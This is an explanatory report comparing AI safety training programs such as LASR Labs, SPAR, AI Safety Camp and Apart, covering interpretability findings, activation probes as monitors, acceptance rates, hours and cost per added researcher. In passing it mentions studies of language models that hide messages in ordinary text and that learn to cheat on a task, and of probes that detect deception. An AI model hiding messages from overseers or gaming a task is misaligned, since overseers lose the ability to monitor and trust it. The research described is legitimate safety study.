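When two prompts had different continuations, the output stayed almost the same for a while as $\alpha$ increased, then jumped, and then stayed almost the same again. One such pair was "The house at the end of the street was very", which Qwen2-0.5B continues with "quiet", and the same words with "in" instead of "very", which it continues with "a". For similar prompts, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", $d$ rose in a nearly straight line, as it would if the model responded evenly.

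Janiak and colleagues concluded that the residual stream is divided into **stable regions**. Activations can move within a region without much effect on the output, but a small step across a boundary changes the output greatly. Similar prompts probably share a region, while dissimilar prompts lie in different regions, so the path between their activations crosses a boundary.

They repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, using Qwen2 and OLMo models with up to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models. They were absent in models with random weights and became sharper during training, so models learn these regions. The team illustrated this with maps of a flat slice through the residual stream, where the color of each point shows which of three real prompts the output resembles. The colors blend smoothly before training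 and later form solid patches with sharp borders.

Earlier researchers had divided networks into much smaller pieces called polytopes, within which none of the network's internal gates switches on or off. Hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer alone switched along a path that seemed to cross only one boundary between stable regions. A model has too many polytopes to describe one by one, but it might be possible to describe it by its stable regions if there are few enough of them. The team did not estimate the number of stable regions.

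The evidence that regions correspond to meaning is weaker. The team wrote only three similar and three different pairs by hand. They also divided each curve by its total change, $d(1)$, so the plots show the shape of the change but not its size, which should be small for two prompts in the same region. In the larger sample from books, the pairs with the smoothest curves consistently ended in the same token, and those with the sharpest jumps ended in different ones. The team took this as further support, but one of the smooth pairs matched a sentence about someone striking up a tune with one about the sale of furniture, and both broke off at "the". After a single layer, the activations at the last position probably depend mostly on the last word, so the experiment may have sorted prompts by their last word rather than by meaning. The jumps were smoother but still present when the team started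 from layer 7.

The main practical lesson, however one interprets the regions, is that seeing no effect from a weak push along some direction doesn't show that the direction does nothing, because a somewhat stronger push might cross a boundary. The team saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, the family that Chanin's team and many other SAE researchers use.

### From SAEs back to probes

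Absorption soon became a standard check for new SAEs. SAEBench, a set of tests for comparing SAEs that appeared at ICML 2025, measures it. ML Anthology's *Chanin, David* lists both Bloom and Chanin among the benchmark's authors.

Chanin and colleagues had some hope that Meta-SAEs would help with absorption. A Meta-SAE breaks an SAE's latents into parts by training a second SAE on their directions. A latent for Einstein, for example, splits into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". In 2025, Bart Bussmann, who had worked on Meta-SAEs, and several colleagues proposed a more direct remedy, the Matryoshka SAE. Its latents form nested groups, like Russian dolls, and each smaller group has to reconstruct the activations without the latents outside it. A "starts with S" latent in the smallest group still has to activate on "short", because that group has no more specific latent to represent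 it. This reduces absorption considerably but makes reconstruction slightly worse.

By then, some researchers had begun to doubt whether SAEs were worth improving. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, announced that it would give them lower priority. In its tests, ordinary linear probes had detected harmful requests better than SAE latents had. Absorption is one plausible reason, since a detector made from a few latents misses the cases that those latents miss. Chanin kept working on SAEs at MATS. He once had Claude spend a night trying to improve an SAE on an artificial benchmark, the kind of incremental work that might previously have taken a newcomer weeks, and the F1 score rose from 0.88 to 0.95.

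LASR's best-documented interpretability project of 2025 used probes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted to recognize conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm, such as those about medical or investment decisions. They had GPT-4o write training examples and trained probes on layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. A basic probe scores one list of activations, but a conversation has one list for every token. The best probe overall learned how much weight to give each token's score and took the weighted average. Probes that used only the last token did badly, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

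The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models that the team had prompted or trained for the same task, and used about a millionth of the computation. They need so little because the monitored model has already computed the activations they use. Adding 32 training examples from the setting where a probe will be used noticeably improved it.

The best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations when allowed false alarms on 1% of the other conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. If one conversation in a hundred is high-stakes, the probe would raise 43 correct alarms and 99 false ones per 10,000 conversations. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using a probe as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a language model. This combination beat either method alone while using the same amount of compute. GPT-4o labeled the test conversations,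 and the team discarded those it found ambiguous, so real conversations may be harder to classify.

### Acceptances by cohort

| Cohort | Length | Pay | Acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12 weeks, part- or full-time | none | 4 of 5 groups, at NeurIPS workshops or ICLR |
| Summer 2024 | 12 weeks | meals and travel | all 5 papers, at NeurIPS workshops |
| Spring 2025 | 13 weeks | £11,000 | half of the papers, at NeurIPS |
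| Summer 2025 | 13 weeks | £11,000 | not given |
| Summer 2026 | 13 weeks | £11,000 | not given |

There was also a winter 2026 cohort, for which LASR has not given a rate either.

The unpaid 2023 groups, some of whose members may have worked part-time, did almost as well as the full-time teams of 2024. The difference was one paper, with five groups in 2023 and five papers in 2024.

LASR Labs lists five papers from 2024, three of them about interpretability: the absorption paper, the stable regions paper, and a study of artificial activations made from SAE latents. The other two are about models that hide messages in ordinary text and models that learn to cheat on a task from feedback within a conversation. Largely the same people wrote the stable regions and artificial activations papers, so the cohort probably had four teams, one of which wrote two papers.

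LASR counts three papers at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025, but does not name them. One was an oral presentation, which only a small share of accepted papers receive. This was the absorption paper, listed in the conference program under *Oral 4A Language Model 2*. Nawab (2026), in an email to potential applicants titled *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!*, seems to credit the oral to the spring 2025 cohort, but the project dates from summer 2024. If the other two papers came from spring 2025, "half" means two papers out of four. The study of high-stakes conversations is a likely candidate for one of them, since it came out in June 2025, a month after that cohort finished. If it was one of them, at least two of the three NeurIPS papers were about interpretability.

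The oral is a poor guide to what a team can do in one program, because it took place more than fourteen months after the 2024 cohort ended. Soon after the program, the team had a workshop paper, *A Is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024). In its abstract, they described absorption as a problem "related to" encouraging sparsity when features occur together. In the conference version, they stated that sparsity causes absorption when features form a hierarchy. That version also has a sixth author, Satvik Golechha, who now supervises LASR teams.

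The spring 2025 papers are better evidence for LASR's model. The NeurIPS deadline that year was May 15, six days after the cohort finished, so those teams must have had nearly complete papers by the end of the thirteen weeks. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of all submissions, so four papers of average quality would have had about a 26% chance of at least two acceptances. The result therefore doesn't show that LASR's papers were better than average. But most of the competition came from established researchers, and an average NeurIPS submission would be a good result for a team of newcomers.

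## How hard each program is to enter and who should choose

LASR Labs' staff choose participants with a skills test and an interview. Mentors choose them at SPAR, and project leads choose them at AI Safety Camp. Apart invites the teams that did the best work over a weekend. These methods reflect different views about how much a few hours can show about a newcomer and who is best placed to judge.

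### Choosing your own team

For its 2024 edition, AI Safety Camp told applicants to write for the lead of their favorite project. The organizers would step in only if a project got more applications than its lead could handle. Leads have more reason to read carefully than an organizer with thirty teams to fill, because they will work with the people they choose for three months. But many leads have never selected anyone before, and those who are fairly new to research may find it hard to distinguish an applicant who can do the work from one who only writes well about it.

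The organizers have preferred not to make up for this by being strict about who becomes a lead. In the comments on AI Safety Camp's fundraiser for 2026, Linsefors explained that projects only have to meet a minimum standard and do not compete with each other. Chris Leong, a former lead who had just donated, wanted more filtering for the newcomers' sake, but Linsefors replied that every project already needs a theory of impact that makes sense. Tristan Williams, another former lead, had benefited from the camp's approach. He thought he probably had too little experience to lead a project at SPAR, but the camp accepted him largely for his idea. Accepting a weak lead does more harm than accepting a weak participant, because the lead goes on to choose several other people.

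SPAR's mentors are better judges of technical answers. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant describes applying to five projects for Fall 2025 and having two half-hour interviews, each about the project and what they had written about it. This is a sensible way to find someone who can help with that project.

Letting each mentor choose applicants is a less reliable way to find the people with the most potential. SPAR warns that mentors often want very specific skills, so brilliant applicants with other skills miss out. No one seems to be responsible for noticing a strong applicant whom every mentor passed over. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 post that analyzes rejection letters from many programs, lists one from SPAR as a "Top 10% Rejection". If that means the top 10% of all applicants, a single ranking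 would probably have admitted everyone who got this letter, because SPAR has room for more than 10%.

Leaving the decision to dozens of mentors also makes administrative mistakes more likely. The Fall 2025 applicant first received a rejection from every project. Both mentors who had interviewed them then asked whether they had got in, and were surprised to hear that they hadn't. The cause was apparently a misunderstanding about how selection worked, and Kairos let the applicant join.

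### A test or a piece of work

LASR Labs gives the same test to everyone who passes its first round. According to the same applicant, the test has ten multiple-choice questions on the basics of machine learning, one general programming problem and two problems on older machine learning methods. LASR does not ask for references, so people without well-known contacts can show what they know. The test also means supervisors don't have to read hundreds of essays.

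The applicant was shocked by how basic the material was, but it is relevant to interpretability. A linear probe is a simple classifier of the older kind, and LASR's absorption team relied on the F1 score, which the test covers. A more serious problem is that the applicant guessed many of the multiple-choice answers and still scored 544 out of 600. The test also doesn't assess whether someone can choose a good question or will distrust a result that looks too good. The interview may assess this, but the applicant declined the interview after accepting another offer.

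They also disliked having to accept a place before seeing any projects, which is risky for someone who already knows what they want to work on. LASR does this so that participants can compare projects in week 0. A SPAR applicant can avoid the risk by applying only to projects they like.

Apart selects people by the research they do, which is the test closest to the actual job. But the 48-hour limit favors people who work fast and present well, and leaves little time to rule out other explanations for a result. A team report also doesn't show who did what. Miller and Neo's work on the "an" neuron shows that a weekend can reveal talent, but it isn't evidence of how much talent Apart missed.

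Astra, a full-time fellowship that the same applicant joined, gives applicants for its empirical track a research topic and five hours to form hypotheses, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation. This is a useful compromise that tests people individually and takes much less of their time than a weekend. It probably measures research ability better than LASR's test does, but every presentation needs a competent assessor, and these programs are short of such people.

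### How many people get in

The table includes one more remote program, the Summer of Open AI Research. EleutherAI, a community of open-source AI researchers, first ran it in August 2025.

| Program and round | Applicants | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR, Fall 2025 | about 1,700 to 2,000 | 309 | 15 to 18% |
| AI Safety Camp, 2023 | 219 | about 52 | about 24% |
| AI Safety Camp, 2024 | 222 to 245 | about 130 | 53 to 59% |
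| AI Safety Camp, 2025 | 405 | not given | perhaps 25 to 40% |
| LASR Labs | not given | not given | not given |
| Summer of Open AI Research, 2025 | over 500 | 142 | at most 28% |

SPAR's acceptance rate is an estimate. The applicant puts it at around 18%, without giving a source. With 309 participants, that would mean about 1,700 applicants. In its job advertisement, SPAR reports more than 2,000 applicants per round, which would make the rate 15% or less. Before the round, SPAR had expected to accept just over 200 people.

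AI Safety Camp received 405 applications for 2025, which it described as an increase of 65%. That implies about 245 for 2024, but *Funding case AI Safety Camp* gives 222 team applications for that year, a count that may have left out late ones. The number of projects rose by only 19%, to 32, so the camp must have become harder to enter unless its teams grew a lot. If teams had five members each, as in 2024, about 160 people got in, or 40% of applicants. The camp's stipend budget, at $1,000 per team member, suggests only about 100 people, or 25%, but it may exclude those who said they didn't need the money.

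LASR Labs has not announced how many people apply or receive offers. The closest comparison is Pivotal, another full-time fellowship, which LASR Labs lists among similar programs. Pivotal accepts about 3% of applicants and estimates that programs like its own accept 1 to 5%. LASR's acceptance rate is probably close to that range, since it pays a stipend and covers flights.

Apart's numbers don't give an acceptance rate for its fellowship. There is one fellow for every 48 sprint participants, or about 2%, but many participants never asked for a fellowship. The share of projects that lead to a fellowship, 2 to 8%, is closer to an acceptance rate, though some project teams probably didn't want a fellowship either.

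Entering through an Apart sprint takes far more time per place than applying to SPAR. The SPAR applicant spent nine hours on applications and interviews. If that is typical and 18% get in, applicants spend about 50 hours for each place. If members of a sprint team work 20 hours each over the weekend, and 2 to 8% of projects lead to a fellowship, the figure for Apart is 250 to 1,000 hours. Sprint work is still useful to people who don't get a fellowship, because it gives them practice and sometimes a report worth showing. An application essay is of little use after the mentor says no.

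### What SPAR's odds mean for an applicant

SPAR has published more detail about admissions than the other programs. In Fall 2025, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got into at least one, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. These numbers seem to support SPAR's advice to apply to many projects.

We can work out the chance per application by assuming that every application by the same person has the same chance $p$ and that the results are independent. Someone who sends $n$ applications then gets in somewhere with probability

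$$A = 1 - (1-p)^n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - (1-A)^{1/n}$$

Assuming people in the three groups typically sent 1.5, 4 and 8 applications, the chance of acceptance per application, $p$, is about 9%, 5% and 5%. If the last group had had the same $p$ as the first, 52% of its members would have got in.

This doesn't mean that people who apply widely write worse applications. SPAR's mentors evaluate each application separately, but one person's results are correlated because the same experience is behind every application. Suppose that a fifth of applicants have a 40% chance with any project and everyone else has a 2% chance, however many applications they send. The shares accepted would be 13%, 24% and 32%, close to the real ones. The strong applicants mostly get in after a few attempts, and further applications come mainly from people whose chances are low.

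The numbers also don't measure how much sending more applications helps, because applicants chose how many to send. Those who sent eight may have had more time, more motivation or skills that suited more projects, so they might have done better than others even if they had sent only two. Some who sent one, though, may have chosen a project that suited them unusually well. An extra application probably helps a little if it doesn't take time away from the others, but the rise from 13% to 33% could be mostly due to differences between people who apply widely and those who don't.

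The choice of project may matter more. The most popular project had 249 applications and the least popular had five. If each had four places, which is about the average, an applicant's chance would be 1.6% at the first and 80% at the second, though a mentor can still take none of the five if they are unsuitable. SPAR marks projects that have few applications so far, but the mark attracts applicants, so the advantage may not last long.

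Mentors have many applications to read. If each application has a 5% chance of success, 309 places imply around 6,000 applications, or more than 75 per project. At five minutes each, reading one project's applications would take over six hours, or three weeks' work for a mentor who gives SPAR the minimum of two hours a week. The mentor with 249 applications would need more than 20 hours.

MATS also used to have each stream (a mentor or group of mentors with their own research area) review its own applications, but in summer 2026 it reviewed them centrally for the first time. For a program with as many projects as SPAR, a central first round would save mentors hours, and they could still make the final choice. It might also catch strong applicants who applied to the wrong projects, though MATS's change doesn't show that central review picks better people.

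### Five times as many applicants as expected

EleutherAI's organizers set up its summer program at short notice and without a budget, to give newcomers to its online community something to work on. Researchers from EleutherAI, Apart, the AI company Cohere and elsewhere offered 12 projects, some on mechanistic interpretability. The organizers expected about 100 applications and got more than 500 in two weeks. After what they called a "somewhat chaotic review process", they accepted 142 people, or about 12 per project, three times as many per project as at SPAR.

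Two projects stopped after the first week, and 99 people were still active at the end. In effect, part of the selection took place during the program, as people found out whether they liked the work and had time for it. This approach takes the organizers little work and lets more people try the research, but a mentor with 12 newcomers has little time for each, and people who leave can disrupt a team's plans.

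The results were good for an unfunded program. At least four papers appeared at conference workshops, and most of the participants involved were publishing for the first time. In one paper, two participants used persona vectors (directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits) to reduce false statements by language models. But nobody knows what the same mentors would have achieved with the best 50 applicants, so the program doesn't show that careful selection is unnecessary.

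### Does a low acceptance rate mean a better program?

An acceptance rate depends on how many people apply as much as on how good the program is. The applicant in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* applied to seven programs. Suppose 700 people apply to the same seven, and each program has 20 places. Each program then accepts about 3% of its applicants, although there are enough places for 20% of them. If each person applied to only one program and applicants were spread evenly, the same number of people would get in, but each program would accept 20%.

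A low rate does give a program more people to choose from, but it only benefits from this if it can tell which of them will do good research. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let $a$ be the share accepted and $r$ the correlation between the selectors' ranking and how well people would later do. If ability follows a normal distribution, the people accepted are on average better than the whole pool by

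$$r \cdot \frac{\varphi(z)}{a}$$

standard deviations, where $z$ is the cutoff that leaves a share $a$ above it and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the normal curve at that point. A program that accepts 3% with a correlation of 0.3 gains 0.68 standard deviations. One that accepts 18% gains only 0.44 with the same correlation, but 0.73 if it can raise the correlation to 0.5.

SPAR could get better participants than a program six times as selective if its applicants were equally good and its mentors were better at judging them. The applicants are probably not equally good, because a stipend and an office in London attract people who would not consider an unpaid program. Whether SPAR's mentors are better judges is unknown, since none of the four programs has published a correlation between how it ranked people and what they later did.

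## Do more hours and more senior mentors give better interpretability research?

LASR Labs' summer 2024 cohort produced five workshop papers from what were probably four teams, while AI Safety Camp listed eight papers from its first 74 teams. LASR's full-time hours and more experienced mentors probably explain part of the difference, but LASR also pays its participants, selects them differently and tells every team to write a paper. The publication records alone can't show how much the hours or the mentors matter.

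### Who the mentors are

LASR Labs named nine current and recent mentors in its call for winter 2027. Three work at the UK AI Security Institute and three at Google DeepMind. The others are at Apollo Research, at both Cambridge and Anthropic, and at Arcadia Impact, which runs LASR. The mentors cover several topics, including mechanistic interpretability.

SPAR also has mentors from Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, but none of them offered any of its 19 mechanistic interpretability projects in Spring 2026. Six of the 19 came from people who described themselves only as independent, and five from university researchers, including Dawn Song, a well-known computer security professor at Berkeley. Apollo and two smaller research organizations, Simplex and Poseidon Research, offered one each. SPAR labeled six more projects "developmental interpretability", which normally means studying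 how a network's internals change during training, but two of them are really about making a model's calculations reproducible.

Independent researchers can be senior, and SPAR does set a minimum standard for mentors. Undergraduates can mentor only in exceptional circumstances, according to SPAR's *Apps now open for Spring 2026*. AI Safety Camp has a lower bar. It considers anyone who has completed an earlier camp experienced enough to lead a research project, so a participant in one edition can run a team in the next.

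The mentor pools overlap a little. Two of the nine mentors on LASR's list, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute and Andrew Draganov of Arcadia Impact, also offered SPAR projects in Spring 2026. SPAR has more than 130 mentors, so few of its participants get a mentor who also works with LASR. Africa and Draganov have seen both formats, so they are well placed to judge what full-time work adds. Stefan Heimersheim, who supervised LASR's stable regions paper, and Noah Siegel of Google DeepMind have mentored for both LASR and the Pivotal fellowship.

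Mentors also decide what newcomers work on. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2, 2026) sorts the public projects and mentor streams of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp by research theme. Garg sees each project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn. This approach is useful for seeing what is on offer, but counting projects gives one with a few part-time participants the same weight as one with a full-time fellow. If SPAR's 19 interpretability projects each had three participants working ten hours a week for thirteen weeks, they would total about 7,400 hours, roughly as much as four or five LASR teams.

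### Person-hours per project

A team of $n$ people who each work $h$ hours a week for $w$ weeks has

$$H = n \times h \times w$$

person-hours for its project. The last row of the table gives $H$ for each program.

| | AI Safety Camp | SPAR | Apart fellowship | LASR Labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a week | 10 or more | 5 to 20 | 10 to 30 | about 40 |
| Length | 14 weeks | 3 months | 4 to 8 months | 13 weeks |
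| Place | online | online | online | London |
| Pay | none planned for 2026 | none | normally none | £15,000 |
| Team size | usually 3 to 5, with the lead | 3 or 4 on average | not given | 3 or 4 |
| Mentor time | lead works 10 or more hours a week | 2 to 10 hours a week | under 7 hours per fellow in total (2024 budget) | not given |
| Person-hours | 420 to 700 | 195 to 1,040 | 510 to 3,150 | 1,440 to 1,920 |

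The LASR figure leaves out week 0, when participants are still choosing a project. The camp figure assumes everyone works exactly the required ten hours. SPAR's average team size comes from the 309 participants on 80 projects in Fall 2025 and from a Kairos job advertisement that lists more than 400 participants and 130 mentors per round. The Apart figure assumes three fellows and uses Apart Research's stated hours and length for its fellowship.

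Part-time does not always mean fewer total hours. An Apart fellow who worked 30 hours a week for eight months would put in about 1,050 hours, twice as many as a LASR participant. An earlier version of SPAR's website gave a range of 5 to 100 hours a week for a whole team. At the top of that range, a project would get 1,300 hours, close to the total for a LASR team of three. Few people who also have a job or are studying for a degree can keep up these hours, so typical part-time projects are probably much nearer the bottom of these ranges.

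### Do the papers follow the hours?

In the camp's first eight editions, the average team had 3.4 people who each worked about 100 hours, or about 340 hours per team. A LASR team works four to six times as many hours, but in 2024 LASR had nearly twelve times as many papers per team, more than it would have had if papers were proportional to hours.

One possible reason is that an unfinished project yields no paper. If a typical project needs 1,000 hours to become publishable, a team with 340 hours will publish only if it is lucky or has chosen an unusually easy project, while a team with 1,500 has time for a failed first attempt. Extra hours would then raise the number of papers more than proportionally. But the camp's organizers say they were not trying to produce papers, whereas LASR is built around them. This difference in goals could account for much of the gap even if both kinds of team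 did equally good research.

Among the camp's 2025 interpretability teams, total hours had almost no relation to whether a team produced a paper. At ten hours a week for thirteen weeks, the team of 23 that studied differential equations had about 3,000 hours, more than any LASR team, and ended with intermediate results. The four people who trained probes for deception submitted a workshop paper after about six weeks, or 240 hours at the required minimum. They may have worked much more than the minimum, but hardly as many hours as the larger team. Adding beginners to a project doesn't help much if somebody has to find separate work for each of them and combine the results.

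The paper count is also a poor guide to which of these teams did better research. It includes the deception team's paper, whose main check was inconclusive, but not the planning team's careful forum post on the errors of sparse autoencoders.

Counting is no easier at LASR, where a preprint is enough to meet the program's goal. Its recent highlights include a best paper award at an ICML 2025 workshop. The award is a distinction, but workshops usually welcome short and unfinished work and have a lower bar for acceptance than main conferences. Even the absorption paper, which later became a NeurIPS oral, had been accepted only at a workshop soon after the program ended.

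LASR provides the best comparison within one organization. Its full-time 2024 teams did only slightly better than its unpaid 2023 groups, whose members could work part-time. This suggests that full-time work is not essential for producing a workshop paper, provided that the mentor and the organizers push for one. The evidence would be stronger if we knew how many of the 2023 participants worked part-time.

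### Refusal, part-time and then full-time

Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso began studying refusal in a part-time SPAR team, and the work led to a NeurIPS paper after Arditi continued it full-time at MATS. This is the most persuasive evidence in the record that more hours and a more senior mentor help, because the question and two of the researchers stayed the same. However, the full-time work also built on what they had done at SPAR, and the project has attracted attention because it succeeded, while other teams may have moved to full-time work and found nothing.

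This case may be better evidence that senior mentors help than that long hours do. Dropping the plan to map the whole circuit took research taste, and a part-time team could have made the same decision. Long hours probably mattered more afterwards, when the team had to show that the result held for models of very different sizes.

### Senior mentors or experienced participants?

Good mentors usually work with good participants, so it is hard to tell how much either contributes to the quality of the research. PIBBSS, a research fellowship that brings academics from other disciplines into AI safety, attracted more senior fellows in 2024 than before. Its organizers concluded that this had led to more sophisticated and complete research, and one mentor rated one of the results as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp". The organizers were judging their own program, but their account suggests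 that the participants' seniority may also explain good papers, independently of mentors and hours.

LASR benefits from this too. Its past participants include undergraduates, but also engineers with ten years at Google and people with doctorates in physics or chemistry. It looks for machine learning engineering experience. SPAR does not require research experience and says many of its participants have none. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts programs in a grid by how ready applicants should be, and describes the top level as "competitive, usually full-time". Its author filled in the grid with help from Claude and calls the placements partly a matter of feeling. Still, few people in the field would dispute that full-time programs tend to be more selective.

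One participant made the same point about the camp in the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. They thought its projects were of lower quality than those at MATS, but also that its people were more junior, which made the camp closer to an early educational program. On this view, the results mostly reflect how much the participants knew when they started, rather than the ten-hour week.

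The evidence from Apart is mixed. An established researcher co-authored most of its early interpretability papers, but the work on the "an" neuron began in a weekend hackathon. So newcomers can do good interpretability work without senior supervision when the question is small and experiments on the model give quick results, though it is less clear that they would know what to study next.

Apart is now well placed to separate the effect of mentors from the effect of hours. Its original and partnered fellowships are both remote and take 10 to 30 hours a week, but partnered fellows get expert mentors. If partnered fellows consistently produced better research, the difference could not be due to full-time work, though it might still be due to better research questions or different fellows.

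SPAR has enough variety to study both factors at once, since its participants work 5 to 20 hours a week and its mentors range from independent researchers to professors. But it has few interpretability projects. If half of the projects with senior mentors led to a main-conference paper, compared with a quarter of the others, SPAR would need about 58 projects of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 19 projects a round, that would take about six rounds, or three years. LASR, with around five teams per cohort, would need far longer.

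### What people say part-time work prevents

AI Safety Camp told an applicant for its 2025 edition that it used to let participants join more than one team, but those who did usually ran out of time and dropped one of the projects. It now allows only one team per person. Two projects at ten hours a week each would take only half the hours of a full-time job, so the problem is probably the job or degree that participants already have. The project is the easiest commitment to drop, especially when it is unpaid.

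Pay matters partly because it lets participants spend more hours on their projects. AI Safety Camp describes its stipends of $1,000 to $1,500 as a commitment device and says they let young researchers concentrate on the project without taking side jobs. When the organizers invited project leads for 2026, they had no money for stipends and expected that, if a grant came through, they would pay only people in low-income countries. LASR's stipend means its participants don't need side jobs. If LASR's teams are more reliable, the stipend may matter as much as the shared office.

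A project can be limited by its number of weeks as much as by its hours of work. Many SPAR mentors invite participants back for another project or hire them, which suggests that three months is often too short to finish a project. Work also continues past the end of full-time programs. Pivotal's fellowship lasts nine weeks, or about 360 hours, and around 70% of recent fellows continued on funded extensions of up to six months. A program's official length seems to be a poor measure of how long the research takes in either format.

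Part-time hours may hurt interpretability research more than research in other fields, because interpretability experiments can be quick. Someone who works all day can try dozens before the next meeting, while someone with two free evenings a week can try far fewer. A part-time researcher loses much less in a field where each experiment means training a model for three days, since the model can train while they are busy elsewhere.

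### An hour of a mentor's time

Meetings take a larger share of a part-time week. According to SPAR's earlier website, mentors were expected to meet the whole team weekly and each participant every week or two. If each meeting lasts an hour and the individual ones are every two weeks, a participant spends an hour and a half a week in meetings. That is 30% of a five-hour week, but less than 4% of a full-time week. A mentor with three participants spends two and a half hours a week in meetings, which is more than SPAR's minimum of two and doesn't include time spent reading results.

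Each hour of mentoring also supports more hours of research on a full-time team. If a mentor gives five hours a week, that time guides 30 hours of research at SPAR, with three participants working ten hours each, or 120 to 160 hours with a LASR team. Because experienced mentors are the scarcest resource in the field, this is a better argument for full-time programs than the publication records are. The argument holds even if a full-time hour produces no better research than a part-time one.

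A full-time team can also waste more time on a mistake. If a team misunderstands its mentor and nobody notices until the next weekly meeting, a SPAR team has wasted 30 hours and a LASR team up to 160. LASR reduces this risk by having its own staff manage the projects and by putting participants in an office with other researchers. A full-time remote program without such support might well do worse than LASR, even with the same mentors and hours.

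AI Safety Camp's leads are usually less experienced than SPAR's mentors, but they must work at least ten hours a week on the project, so a team of five has someone who knows the plan and is doing the research alongside them. This may well be better for keeping a project going than two hours a week from a professor, but the professor is probably better at noticing when the project has stopped being worthwhile.

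### AI agents and the ten-hour week

AI agents could reduce the disadvantage of part-time work. A participant can start an agent on experiments in the evening and read the results after work the next day. Chanin had Claude improve a sparse autoencoder overnight, and someone with a day job could have done the same. Part-time programs last about as many weeks as LASR, so their participants' agents could run for just as long.

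LASR has responded sooner than this reasoning suggests it needs to. It promised guidance on automating research in its call for summer 2026, and added automated research skills to the reasons for applying in its call for winter 2027. A full-time participant has more time to learn these skills and, above all, to check what the agents produce. If an agent generates 50 plots overnight, someone with ten hours a week has about twelve minutes to check each one, even if they do nothing else that week, and a newcomer who can't yet tell a real feature from an artifact will need longer.

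Agents also cost money to run. A SPAR project can apply for up to $30,000 in research expenses, while AI Safety Camp's budget for its 12th edition allows up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. That difference will matter more, even for work on small models, if the number of experiments a team can try depends on how many agents it can afford.

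## Do the programs add researchers to the field, and at what cost?

A **counterfactual researcher** is someone who does safety research and would not have done so without the program. Suppose a share $p_1$ of a program's $N$ participants become safety researchers, and a share $p_0$ of the same people would have done so anyway. The program has then added

$$N\,(p_1 - p_0)$$

researchers. Alumni job figures give only $p_1$. Participants are already interested in AI safety when they apply, and selective programs take the ones employers would probably have wanted in any case, so $p_0$ may be high. A program with 90% of its alumni in the field adds 10 researchers per 100 participants if 80 would have got there alone. One with 30% adds 20 if only 10 would have.

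Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, argues that placing someone in a job makes the field grow only if nobody equally good would have filled it. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no ties to the programs, audited 17 of them, including all four covered here. None had published a comparison of participants with similar people who did not take part.

### Arb Research's count of AI Safety Camp alumni

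AI Safety Camp has come closest to estimating how many researchers it adds and at what cost. Its organizers paid Arb Research, a consulting firm, $10,000 to assess the camp's impact. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) chose to measure that impact by counting new researchers. They treated a field's output as the product of the number of researchers, their effort, their productivity and how well they are matched to projects. Only the number of researchers can grow without limit, and a program of a few months probably has little lasting effect on the other three factors.

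A survey of participants from every edition of the camp got 24 replies, from about a tenth of them. Four respondents said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going.

People with strong feelings about a program are more likely to answer a survey, so the Arb team also looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. All three editions were online, and enough time had passed for people to publish something else. Twenty-one of the participants had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting their camp project or its follow-ups. The team then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed course because of the camp.

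Holton and Yagudin got a lower bound of 1.6% (4 out of 249) by assuming that the camp had changed nothing for anyone who didn't answer the survey. They considered the 7.9% more reasonable, and Holton settled on 5 to 10% with 70% confidence. That is probably too confident, because sampling error alone gives a 70% interval of roughly 5.5 to 11% for eight cases in 101. Holton's range therefore barely allows for the possibility that some of the eight would have become safety researchers anyway.

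They named Fabien Roger, who went on to the safety organization Redwood Research, as a typical example of the eight. They did not credit the camp with every alumnus's success. For example, they thought it had probably played a smaller part in Michael Pokorny's move from software engineering at Google to OpenAI's Superalignment team. Holton had expected to find almost no real changes in career path and was surprised by how many there were.

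### From a conversion rate to a price

If the organizers spend $B$ dollars a year on $N$ participants, and a share $r$ of them become counterfactual researchers, each one costs

$$C = \frac{B}{N r}$$

The organizers had proposed yearly budgets between $60,000 and $300,000, and Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants a year. The last row of the table applies the survey's lower bound to the same budgets.

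| Share who become counterfactual researchers | $60,000 a year | $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% | $37,500 | $187,500 |

The middle range was $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher, and AI Safety Camp quoted only that range in its fundraising appeal. It pairs the small budget with the low conversion rate and the large budget with the high one. This makes sense if the expensive version converts twice as many people, but nobody has measured whether it does. If budget doesn't affect conversion, the cheap version costs $6,000 to $12,000 per researcher and the expensive one $30,000 to $60,000.

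Stipends account for most of the difference between the budgets. For the 2026 edition, AI Safety Camp estimated that $70,000 would pay for 35 projects without stipends and $300,000 for 40 projects with them, or $2,000 and $7,500 per project. Stipends would have to nearly quadruple the conversion rate to keep the cost per added researcher the same. They may still be worth paying because they let people take part who otherwise couldn't afford to.

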